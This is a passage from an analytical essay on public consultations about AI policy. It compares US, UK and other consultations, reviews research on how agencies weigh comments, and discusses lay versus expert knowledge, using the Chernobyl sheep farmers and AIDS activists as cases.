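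Aaronson and Moreno also use "insider" for two kinds of people, those with a voice in the capital and those with a stake in whether AI models are open. A programmer who runs open models at home has a stake in that question and knows a good deal about it, but may never have met an official. The American consultation probably attracted specialists, given its subject and its 52 sub-questions, but they were not necessarily insiders in the political sense. The description fits Colombia better, where academics and the private sector sent 82% of the replies. Individuals were also the majority in Canada, at 83% of respondents to a federal consultation, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*.

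Their other main evidence is that less than 1% of the population responded in each country. This is true of nearly every consultation, so it proves little. To reach 1%, NTIA would have needed about 3.4 million comments, more than any agency could have given much attention. Even three million replies would not be enough if they all came from one profession, whereas a few hundred from a good mix of people could be, just as a survey of a thousand can represent a country. Which groups are missing matters more than the total, and only Colombia collected the kind of personal information, such as ethnicity, sex and disability, that could help to identify them.

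The criticism of publicity is stronger. A government that announces a consultation at think tanks will hear from the people who attend their events. Others may stay away because they doubt their answers will matter. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. Someone with a job and children who shares that doubt could quite reasonably decline to answer 52 sub-questions.

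### Ten thousand comments on the US AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House's science office asked for views on a national AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 comments in just over five weeks, about 31 times as many as NTIA had received in almost the same length of time a year earlier.

*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), gives the fullest count of who commented. IFP used AI to sort the comments and attributed 9,313 of them to individuals, around 40% of whom were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. About 95% of the individual comments concerned AI and copyright, and many focused on AI's effects on artists. IFP judged more than 90% of the individual comments to be extremely short, negative and "non-substantive". It looked for policy ideas in 721 submissions from organisations.

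Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, judged far more of the same comments to be substantive. They also used an AI model, which they told to discard anything unserious, off-topic or too vague. It discarded only 485 comments, less than 5% of the total, including "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" IFP's figure implies that more than 8,300 individual comments lacked substance. Most of the gap must come from how each group defined substance. IFP was looking for recommendations that an official could carry out, while Carvão and colleagues kept any comment with a substantive opinion on AI policy. Two angry sentences from an illustrator about companies training on her drawings would count only under the broader definition.

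Carvão and colleagues sorted the comments they kept into 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last group includes the individuals as well as universities, civil rights groups, trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. For their close reading they chose 45 submissions, all from organisations. Their account of what civil society wants, including audits for bias and ways for people to challenge harmful decisions, therefore reflects the views of advocacy groups and academics much better than those of the 9,000 individuals.

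The AI model also had to assign each comment up to two of six "worldviews", such as wanting faster development, open models or stronger national security. None of the six was opposition to AI itself. The model found no valid second worldview for 463 civil society comments, which Carvão and colleagues describe as deeply sceptical. Many called AI training theft, dismissed the technology as overhyped, or wanted to halt its development. People who reject a technology are hard to fit into categories based on ways of promoting or managing it.

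The companies asked for different things than individuals did. OpenAI, Meta, Google and several venture capital firms asked the federal government to override state AI laws, which they regarded as a confusing patchwork. Amazon and Microsoft stressed energy and computing infrastructure. The companies also disagreed with each other. Anthropic asked for mandatory testing of models that might threaten national security, and Meta opposed export limits on open models while Anthropic supported some. Few companies mentioned discrimination by algorithms. IFP found that the developers of the most capable models tended to avoid ethics and civil rights, while academics concentrated on basic science and infrastructure.

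### Whose concerns reached the final plan

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the comments using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's impact on life, while other groups were more concerned with how AI should develop. The plan mainly matched the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and individuals' concerns featured less.

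Topic modelling can show that two documents discuss the same subjects, but not that one influenced the other, or even that they agree. Comments asking for stricter export controls and comments asking for looser ones may fall under the same topic. The administration could also have chosen its priorities before it read any comments. The executive order that commissioned the plan had already set the aim of sustaining American "AI dominance", and comments from industry were more likely to fit that aim than comments from illustrators.

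IAPP's *AI in every home* compares requests with the plan, which makes it more useful for tracing influence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looked at 755 comments from organisations. Many had asked for AI education and retraining, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry, all of which the plan included. The plan left out other common requests for copyright guidance, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

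The last two matter because organisations, as well as individuals, had asked for them. A well-staffed organisation with a detailed submission could be as unsuccessful as an anonymous artist if it wanted something the administration didn't. Many organisations had also praised the voluntary risk management framework from the government's standards institute. The plan kept the framework but called for removing its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which probably few of those organisations had in mind.

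IAPP treats the plan's pressure on state AI laws as the administration's own idea. That seems too generous to OpenAI, Meta and Google, which had asked for a federal override of those laws. The plan did not include an override, but it discouraged state regulation by telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on some federal funding. It is unclear whether the companies' comments prompted this, because the White House had already supported a moratorium on state AI laws in Congress.

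President Trump did talk about copyright when he announced the plan, arguing that enforcement should not hold back innovation. So the artists' main concern had reached him in some form, and he disagreed with it. The plan had no legal force, but Trump signed three executive orders the same day that bound federal agencies. They covered "woke AI", permits for data centres and exports of American AI, but not copyright.

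### British creators and the opt-out

Creators had more success in Britain, where the government consulted on copyright and AI between December 2024 and February 2025. It offered four options:

- leave the law as it was
- require AI developers to get a licence in all cases
- let developers use copyrighted works freely for data mining, which includes training AI
- allow data mining unless the owner of a work had opted out, with more openness about what developers used

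It announced at the outset that it preferred the opt-out.

Musicians, writers and other creators objected that this would make them responsible for protecting work they already owned. *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders. Paul McCartney and Elton John were among the opponents. Days before the deadline, a member of an online forum for writers also urged others to reply in a post titled *UK Govt consultation on AI and Copyright*, so that the government would not hear only from people invested in technology or corporate publishing.

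The UK government received 11,520 responses to its consultation on copyright and AI. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) counts more than 3,000 that were based on template letters or survey answers from interested organisations. Templates let people take part without knowing what a data mining exception is, because the organisation supplies the technical argument and the respondent adds a name and perhaps a paragraph about their work. The government promised that a human would read every response without using AI, and a team of about 80 officials did so, averaging roughly 144 responses each.

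Among those who used the online form, 88% chose compulsory licensing, 7% chose no change, and 3% chose the government's preferred compromise, an exception with an opt-out. Creators and their industries sent most of the responses, so these figures don't measure British opinion. Most technology companies favoured the opt-out or the broader exception, but some AI companies and researchers disliked the opt-out because they thought it more restrictive than the rules in rival countries.

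Meanwhile, the two houses of Parliament disagreed over copyright and AI as they passed a data bill. They settled the dispute by requiring the government to publish an economic assessment and a report by 18 March 2026, according to another law firm's analysis, Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026). The government also acknowledged that stating a preference in the consultation had been a mistake.

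That report, the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dropped the preference, citing strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' policies. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the same day that the government "no longer has a preferred option" (Computer Weekly, *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*, 2026).

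The government named the responses as a reason for changing its position, which counts as uptake. Creators stopped a change they opposed but didn't get the one they asked for. Many supporters of compulsory licensing were content with copyright law and mainly wanted better enforcement, starting with a duty on AI companies to disclose what they train on. The government offered to develop "best practice" on disclosure instead. Keeping British law unchanged also does less for creators than it might seem, because the large AI companies told the consultation that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States.

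The respondents may still get their way on a smaller issue. Britain gives copyright protection to some works that a computer generates without a human author. Most people who answered the question about this protection wanted to end it, and the government now proposes to do so.

Progress has been slow since then. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty to disclose training data and gathered more than 10,000 signatures. In August 2026 the government replied by pointing to its review of best practice. Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the culture committee, noted in a letter of 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026) that the government had still not set out what regulatory action it would take. She asked when it would launch the consultation it had planned for the summer on digital copies of people's faces and voices, and which minister was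 now responsible for the subject.

A week after Dinenage's letter, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported on a leaked plan for a similar opt-out scheme in Australia.

### Why the same complaint had different results

The American and British governments held consultations within months of each other, received similar numbers of responses, and heard the same complaint from creators. Neither government was sympathetic at first. Only Britain later changed its position, so the number of objections alone can't explain the difference.

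One likely reason is that the two governments asked different questions. Britain asked specifically about copyright and listed compulsory licensing as an option, so officials had to report that 88% chose it. The White House asked what would help America dominate in AI, so it could treat thousands of comments about copyright as outside its question and leave the matter to the courts, where many lawsuits were already under way.

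Power in the legislature probably mattered more. The British government needed Parliament to pass its data bill, and creators had allies there who could delay it, whereas the White House could publish an advisory plan without a vote. British creators also had trade bodies that could write template letters and famous supporters who could get into the newspapers. Aaronson and Moreno recommend that governments use celebrities and other trusted voices to advertise consultations. Celebrities did this rather well in Britain, but they were campaigning against the government's proposal.

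This makes it impossible to say how much the consultation contributed. Ministers might have gone ahead after hearing from 11,520 people if there had been no campaign or parliamentary dispute, but the consultation did give campaigners an official figure showing that only 3% supported the policy.

| Consultation | Open for | Responses | Responses per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, open model weights (2024) | 5 weeks | 326 | 1 |
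| Colombia, AI roadmap (2024) | just over a week | 73 | 1.4 |
| Australia, responsible AI (2023) | 9 weeks | 510 | 19 |
| United States, AI Action Plan (2025) | 5 weeks | 10,068 | 30 |
| United Kingdom, copyright and AI (2024–25) | 10 weeks | 11,520 | 167 |

The rates in the last column, which use rounded population figures, are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI literacy determines who responds. The number of individuals who commented in the United States rose 39-fold in a year, from 241 to 9,313, and Americans' knowledge of AI can't have grown nearly that much. Some of the increase is because the White House attracts more attention than NTIA, but 95% of the individuals wrote about copyright, and artists needed no technical knowledge to see what they could lose.

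Large numbers don't make the respondents representative, although Carvão and colleagues call the American comments "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". If 95% of the individual comments concerned copyright, fewer than 500 dealt only with other issues, such as jobs, surveillance, automated decisions about loans and the risk of losing control of AI. Surveys suggest the public worries about several of these. Civil rights groups wrote about people whom algorithms had denied credit, work or housing, but hardly any of those people responded themselves. They don't belong to a profession with trade bodies and template letters, and many may not know an algorithm was involved.

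## What makes officials give weight to a comment?

A US agency that makes a binding rule has to answer the serious points people raise, but it doesn't have to count how many people raise each one. In principle, a letter from one person denied a loan by an algorithm can therefore carry more weight than 10,000 emails. In practice, officials give most attention to people who know how to write for them, and even those people often fail to change the rule.

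### The duty to answer

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments but doesn't explicitly require them to reply. Courts added that duty, as *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains. For decades, they treated ignoring an important objection as arbitrary, which is a ground for striking down a rule. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court went further and described replying to "significant comments" as something the Act itself requires.

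Courts commonly call a comment significant if it is relevant and if accepting it would mean changing the rule. Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document. Suppose an agency proposed that employers keep the records of their hiring software for six months. It could answer thousands of emails reading "AI has no place in hiring" with a sentence or two. But it would need to respond properly to one letter pointing out that rejected applicants have a year to bring a claim, so an employer could delete the evidence before they do. The writer of that letter needs to know the deadline for claims and to have found the six-month limit in the proposal, but doesn't need to know how the software works.

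Coglianese (2006) found that moving the comment process online had done little to increase comments from citizens, because understanding a proposal still took a lot of technical knowledge and people preferred to do other things on the internet.

Even judges disagree about which comments need an answer. Levin describes two appeals courts that considered the same letter from a land conservancy, which warned that a tax rule might discourage people from making conservation donations. One court held that the Treasury had replied too briefly, while the other held that the letter was too vague to need a reply. A first-time commenter has little chance of knowing whether they have said enough if even a specialist organisation can't be sure.

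The number of people who agree with a comment has little legal weight. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Public Needs a Voice in Policy* quotes one comment from a rulemaking on texting and driving: "Texting should definitely be banned and the ban strictly enforced." Officials can do little with that except add it to a tally, and the process isn't a vote. But a single objection can stop a rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to one criticism. Justice Barrett, dissenting, argued that only one comment in a large file had raised it, and ambiguously at best.

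Court-made requirements give agencies good reason to write very long answers to comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of a standard for fine-particle pollution, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake* argues that such requirements have helped sophisticated parties game the process and have shut others out.

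The duty to answer comments covers only binding rules, so nobody who replied to the requests for information on open-weight models and the AI Action Plan had a legal right to an answer. Most of the research on influence comes from fields such as the environment and finance, where agencies do make binding rules, so it may not fully apply to AI.

### Who gets a rule changed

Lay comments can fail to change a rule even when they are a large majority. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress told the US Treasury, in Section 314 of the USA Patriot Act, to write rules encouraging banks to share information with law enforcement. In *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy*, Cuéllar (2004) studied the 172 comments on the Treasury's proposal. More than 70% came from laypeople and informal groups, who worried about privacy. When the Treasury explained its final rule, it didn't mention privacy, but it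 made various administrative changes in response to businesses and their representatives. No group campaigning for privacy or civil liberties had commented.

Two lay commenters raised a relevant concern but didn't ask for something officials could grant. One opposed every regulation under the Act, although Congress had ordered the Treasury to write some. The other complained of "police state tactics". Cuéllar thinks both would probably have endorsed a lawyer's version of their complaint, which would have asked the Treasury to narrow what law enforcement could obtain.

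Cuéllar (2005) studied comments on three rules about financial privacy, nuclear regulation and campaign finance. The sophistication of a comment affected whether the agency accepted its suggestions, even after he accounted for who sent it. Laypeople nearly always raised concerns relevant to the agency's legal task, and interest groups didn't always raise those concerns.

Sophisticated commenters may also succeed more because they ask for less. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. It takes some expertise to notice that a definition is unclear and ask for a better one.

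Researchers have disagreed about whether businesses influence rules more than other commenters do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies found little evidence that they do. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies responded to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that only business comments influenced what the rules contained.

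So numbers may matter somewhat in practice, even if the law gives them little weight, but identical comments seem to matter less. Steven Balla and colleagues studied mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation persuades thousands of people to send the same text, and found that they had little measurable influence on final rules. When fifty companies object separately to the same deadline, an official learns something about how many firms it would affect, whereas fifty thousand copies of one email may mainly show that the organiser can reach many people.

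Rachel Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. They may remember themselves as more open to data than they were, but their answers fit the legal incentives officials face.

An official can also take a comment seriously and still reject it. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text in response. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. A citation in the final rule is therefore poor evidence that a comment influenced it, since it may only mean that the commenter could afford to sue.

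Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used AI to match 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings to the individual requirements they addressed, such as a deadline or an emissions threshold, and compared each requirement's proposed and final wording. Only 684 of the 12,243 proposed requirements had a matching comment, but the EPA revised about 6,300, so at least 89% of the revisions concerned requirements that no matched comment had addressed. The share that no comment addressed at all is probably lower, because Fan and Yao read only a sample of the comments sent as attachments, and many organisations send theirs that way. Even so, agencies seem to revise much of a rule for their own reasons or because of pressure that doesn't come through comments.

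The EPA revised 69% of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5% of the rest, but the difference within a single rulemaking was too uncertain to rely on. The agency revised requirements with at least one opponent about as often as those with at least one supporter (62.3% and 68.3%). Fan and Yao recorded whether a requirement changed, but not whether it changed in the direction the commenters wanted, so these rates don't prove that opposition is futile.

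They conclude that the inequality comes earlier, in who has the resources to find and contest the requirement that matters. The hiring example makes this plausible, but their comparison of organisations with individuals supports it only weakly. They had to guess from comment titles which commenters were organisations. When they used a stricter method, organisations made up the majority of commenters on only 4 of 111 heavily discussed requirements, too few to compare.

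*The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* provides better evidence that expert help matters, using a random sample of 182 rulemakings. Community groups from the affected areas and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely to get the policy changes they wanted. Change was more likely when public interest law organisations raised environmental justice concerns. Lawyers may choose the cases they can win, which would explain part of the difference.

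### What commenters on AI cite

For their own study, Tran and colleagues found 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and kept only those that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These had attracted 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed short comments, copies and files with little usable text. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited and to help sort those sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

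Longer comments cite more sources, so Tran and colleagues adjusted for length when comparing commenters. In their model, a business comment of typical length cites about four sources, a university comment nearly ten, and an individual's comment two or three. The table gives each group's rate as a multiple of the business rate.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
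| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | no clear difference |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | no clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | no clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that covers everything from news stories to technical reports. Tran and colleagues don't know what most of the sites contained, so these sources may be better than they sound. Industry as a whole still made plenty of legal arguments, since trade associations, which typically represent firms, cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as the firms did. A company can leave the legal arguments to its association and write a short letter about its own products.

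About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review when the commenter cited them. No type of commenter used preprints reliably more than any other.

Commenters of all types commonly cited their own work, although the researchers had expected businesses to do so most, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once. But 38 commenters accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

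In Tran and colleagues' figures, 40.3% of the research papers that universities cited were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. This doesn't match the paper's discussion, where they write that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64.1% of the references were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. An official who relied on a company's paper would therefore more often be relying on work that no independent reviewer had checked.

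### Did companies swamp the regulators?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage that well-resourced groups gain by submitting large volumes of technical information. The duty to answer comments strengthens this tactic, because an agency that fails to address a significant point risks losing in court. Few members of the public can follow an argument that runs to thousands of pages.

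Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture AI policy this way through comments alone. Companies often call for "evidence-based" policy, but they cited sources less than every other kind of organisation. This is useful evidence against the simplest version of the idea, in which firms overwhelm officials with research papers. It is a weaker test of information capture itself, because Wagner's concern is volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes the difference between a company that sends officials 100 pages to read and a charity that sends 10.

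Citations also leave out much of what companies know and regulators don't. An AI developer can write that a proposed safeguard proved unworkable in its internal tests, without citing anything, because it hasn't published the results. The claim is powerful because nobody outside the company can check it. A university has no such inside knowledge, so it has to cite research.

Tran and colleagues point out that companies also influence policy through lobbying, the media and testimony in Congress, where industry has a large advantage over other groups. They also describe earlier research on how AI firms shape the evidence before anyone cites it, by controlling data and computing power and funding academics. A university comment full of references could therefore pass on research that industry paid for.

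Citing more sources doesn't necessarily make a comment more persuasive. Tran and colleagues did not measure how citations affected officials' decisions, and many of the 40 consultations haven't led to a regulation that could be used to test this. A famous company may get attention without citing anything.

For the same reason, Tran and colleagues overstate their findings when they use the term "honest brokers" in their title. The term comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who uses it for experts who widen the range of options before a decision-maker, as opposed to "issue advocates", who argue for one. Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source, and businesses issue advocates because they cite few. But they didn't record which policies the comments supported. A campaign group can cite many kinds of source in favour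 of one policy, which would make it an issue advocate by Pielke's definition.

### The comments that researchers threw away

Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 of the 13,698 comments (76%) for being shorter than two pages, reasoning that short comments seldom contain anything substantive. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the dropped comments, and most of the other 2,125 were form letters about a paragraph long. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to count citations.

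But leaving out shorter comments means that the figure of 0.6 for individuals describes only people who wrote two pages or more, who are hardly typical members of the public. Agencies give short comments little weight, so researchers exclude them and then know little about what was in them. The law has no two-page minimum, yet this study would have excluded the letter about the six-month limit on hiring records, which would fit in a paragraph.

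Near-duplicate comments raise a similar problem. Tran and colleagues print two as an example of what they removed. In one, an artist in the animation industry says that AI threatens their job, and in the other, the owner of a small animation company says that it threatens their business. The second makes the same argument, so it adds nothing to a study of citations, but it does show that an employer, as well as an employee, expects to lose work.

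### Should personal experience count as evidence?

Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, argue that the present system wastes what ordinary people know. They distinguish three kinds of argument: technical arguments, arguments about competing interests, and arguments that draw on a community's own history and experience, often told as a story. Organisations make the first two kinds well. Judges mostly fault agencies for ignoring those two kinds, so officials have little reason to look for stories.

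Holm and Goodwin searched 88,925 comments on five energy and climate rules for technical keywords. Organisations used such terms extensively, while individuals mostly used them in form letters written by national campaign groups. Accounts of personal experience were rare and came from individuals. One person, who had commuted by bicycle for more than 40 years in five metropolitan areas, wrote that drivers' behaviour since the pandemic had made cycling harder. After this account, the letter reads much like a campaign template.

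Templates help get people to take part, as the British copyright consultation showed, but they can replace what commenters know better than officials do, which is their own experience. An illustrator who signs a standard letter about AI training probably won't mention which clients stopped calling, or when, so the agency gets less information even though the campaign gets more responses.

Another argument for listening to laypeople is that many rules depend on values as well as facts. Experts can estimate how likely someone is to misuse bank records, but they have no special authority on how much privacy is worth giving up to catch a criminal. In *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, Mendelson (2011) argued that when a rule depends on such a judgment, agencies should take account of the values people express in mass comments.

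But an agency that followed mass comments would give power to whoever organised the largest campaign. Many commenters may have formed their view from a single email, without hearing the other side or what the alternative would cost. Personal stories are also hard to check, and an official can't tell from even a true story whether a problem affects ten people or a million. If courts required agencies to answer every such story, rules would take even longer to make, and businesses would be as entitled as anyone to submit moving stories about the burden of regulation.

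These objections apply more strongly to treating comments as votes than to treating experience as evidence. The benefits claimant who documents a miscalculated payment is reporting a fact, which an agency might well already have to answer. One such report proves that the error can happen, and ten reports of the same error would be a good reason to audit the program, though not to assume that most payments are wrong. Such reports could be especially valuable for AI systems, because the people affected may notice a mistake before the developer or the agency does.

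The claimant would still have to connect the mistake to a particular line in a proposed rule. Holm and Goodwin suggest technical assistance for this, and Cuéllar proposed a "regulatory public defender" who would put laypeople's concerns in terms an agency has to address. In the Section 314 case, such a lawyer could have turned more than a hundred complaints about privacy into a request for specific limits on access to bank records. The Treasury might still have refused, but it would have found it harder to avoid mentioning privacy.

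## Whose knowledge counts as expertise on AI?

Cuéllar's proposal for a "regulatory public defender" depends on laypeople knowing something worth hearing. Scientists and policymakers have often assumed instead that people object to a technology because they don't understand it, and would accept it if someone explained it properly. Researchers call this view the deficit model.

The deficit model is sometimes right. People who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database are mistaken, and an explanation would help them. But if ignorance were the main reason people worry about AI, those who know more would worry less, and in the Bryson Gillette survey they worried more.

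The sociologist Brian Wynne became one of the model's best-known critics. His *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) traced much of the official interest in the public's grasp of science to a fear among scientists and policymakers that people couldn't or wouldn't understand "correct" messages about risk. He saw this fear clearly in a 1985 report by Britain's Royal Society. He thought this attitude alienated people and so made the problem worse. His evidence came from interviews with sheep farmers.

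### What the sheep farmers knew

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and other British uplands. Officials said at first that the caesium posed no risk, but on 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. They expected the ban to last three weeks.

The arithmetic behind that estimate was sensible. Lambs lose about half their caesium every 12 days, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026). Samples of Cumbrian lamb had contained 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a measure of radioactivity) and the limit was 1,000, so a lamb on clean grass would have been fit to sell in about a week. But the grass wasn't clean. Scientists had studied caesium in clay soils, which bind it, whereas in the acid, peaty soil of the hills it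 stayed mobile, so plants took it up and the sheep kept eating it. The government extended the ban indefinitely in July and didn't lift the last restrictions until 2012.

The farmers probably couldn't have corrected the soil chemistry, but they knew a lot about sheep. Scientists wanted to test whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral, on the ground would bind the caesium, so they fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of the clay. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hillsides would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Scientists also advised farmers to keep their lambs until the radioactivity fell, although the hill farms didn't have enough grass to feed them. Some farmers who followed the advice lost compensation because they hadn't sold in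 time.

Local knowledge had limits too. Farmers wondered whether the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex. This was reasonable, since a reactor there had caught fire in 1957 amid great secrecy, but their knowledge of sheep couldn't settle the question. In *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education reviewer accepted the story of the fenced sheep but was unimpressed by a book that seemed to take Wynne's study as its model. The book's interviews found that local people had great difficulty understanding science and rarely knew where to get reliable information. A farmer could have useful local knowledge and still have these difficulties.

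Wynne's main conclusion was that people decide whether to trust advice partly by how the advisers have behaved before. These advisers had made confident promises, been wrong and not admitted it. Nisbet reports that officials at the time assumed laypeople couldn't handle uncertainty. Yet the farmers came to trust scientists from a local research institute who were open about what they didn't know.

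### What the AIDS activists learned

Unlike the farmers, who had their knowledge before the scientists arrived, American AIDS activists in the 1980s had to acquire theirs. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they learned enough medicine to argue with researchers about clinical trials. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing all the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for his fellow activists. The virologist Douglas Richman remembered an early talk by Harrington as so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor.

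The activists used what they learned to attack the rules on who could join a trial. Researchers wanted patients who were alike and took no other drugs, so that any difference in results would come from the treatment. Terry Sutton had an infection that threatened his sight, but he couldn't join a trial of a drug he hoped would save it because he had already tried another drug. Activists pointed out that such rules also spoiled the data, since some patients lied to get into trials and others broke the rules after joining.

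Doctors were already arguing about this among themselves. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale contrasted "fastidious" trials with "pragmatic" ones, which accept the messiness of ordinary medical practice. The activists took the pragmatic side and won broader entry rules, more varied participants and permission for patients to take other medicines. Some became voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug research at the National Institutes of Health.

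It is hard to know how much of this they owed to learning the science. They had also held protests of more than 1,000 people outside two federal agencies, and researchers needed patients who would enrol in trials and follow instructions. Most of the leading activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men, as were most of the researchers. Expertise also distanced the activists from the people they spoke for. "I never represented people with AIDS," said one who went on to medical school. "I represented activists." A divide grew between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists, and some of the lay experts came to favour the stricter trials they had once attacked.

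### Where expertise stops

Counting sheep farmers and film graduates as experts raises the question of who isn't one. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Evans worried that their fellow sociologists had been so keen to open technical decisions to the public that they had no grounds left for limiting who took part. They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough knowledge to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. A good science journalist may have interactional expertise without being able to run an experiment.

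Collins and Evans reexamined the case of the sheep farmers and concluded that they had contributory expertise in hill farming and lacked only the certificates, so they weren't laypeople. The case is therefore a good reason to consult farmers about sheep, but not to consult a random resident of Cumbria. The AIDS activists had to gain interactional expertise before they could help redesign trials.

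Collins and Evans also separated expertise from political rights. Each citizen gets one vote, however much or little they know. Depending on the case, their approach can call for more public involvement or less.

Wynne replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans had taken for granted what the question was. Experts can best answer how much caesium a lamb contains. But a farmer who thinks the government wants to get rid of hill farming may care more about whether to trust the people doing the tests.

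Whoever decides who has expertise may also be prejudiced. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where prejudice about a speaker's identity leads others to believe them less than they deserve. One of her examples is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. Doubting someone isn't unjust in itself, though. Richman had good reason to doubt Harrington's first lecture, because it was wrong.

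The experience of Brenda Lein, another activist Epstein describes, is closer to Fricker's idea. She had a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, and researchers assumed she was a street protester who knew nothing. They changed their minds when she began to talk about the science. People who can't use the scientific vocabulary don't get that chance to change a listener's mind.

Lund and Teel apply Fricker's related idea of hermeneutical injustice to AI. This injustice occurs when people can't make sense of an experience because their society lacks the concepts for it, as with sexual harassment before it had a name. Lund and Teel use the term for the inability to recognise what an AI system leaves out, such as oral traditions that seldom appear in its training text. This stretches the original meaning, since Fricker was writing about people trying to understand their own lives, not about users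 judging a machine's answers.

### Eric Schmidt's claim

In an American television interview in May 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said AI companies should "define reasonable boundaries" because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible", according to Futurism. He added that no one in government could get it right. Hetzner (2023), writing in *Fortune*, reports that he also feared premature regulation would be too restrictive, and preferred an agreement among the "key players" not to race to the bottom. Government could then build a regulatory structure around whatever the industry had roughly got right, he said.

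He had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, so he had some basis for his low opinion of government expertise. But even if only insiders knew what AI could do, that wouldn't mean they should decide what to allow. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, made this objection a month later in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. He wrote that technology companies had made their own rules for online platforms for 20 years, and that the results included lost privacy, market concentration and misinformation. He expected the pursuit of profit to outpace any safeguards. He conceded that AI could move too fast for the government's existing expertise, but saw this as a reason to build a faster regulator.

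A Fox News opinion piece criticized a different proposal of Schmidt's on free-market grounds, arguing that no small group can grasp all the knowledge spread among "engineers, users and entrepreneurs". Its target was regulators, but the argument would also apply to a handful of companies agreeing on boundaries.

By October, Schmidt had come to favor a larger role for government, saying that governments would need to lead on regulation, though he thought it would be "tough" to foresee every misuse (Harvard Gazette, 2023). Axios later reported his view that companies' guardrails "aren't enough" to control AI that could endanger humanity.

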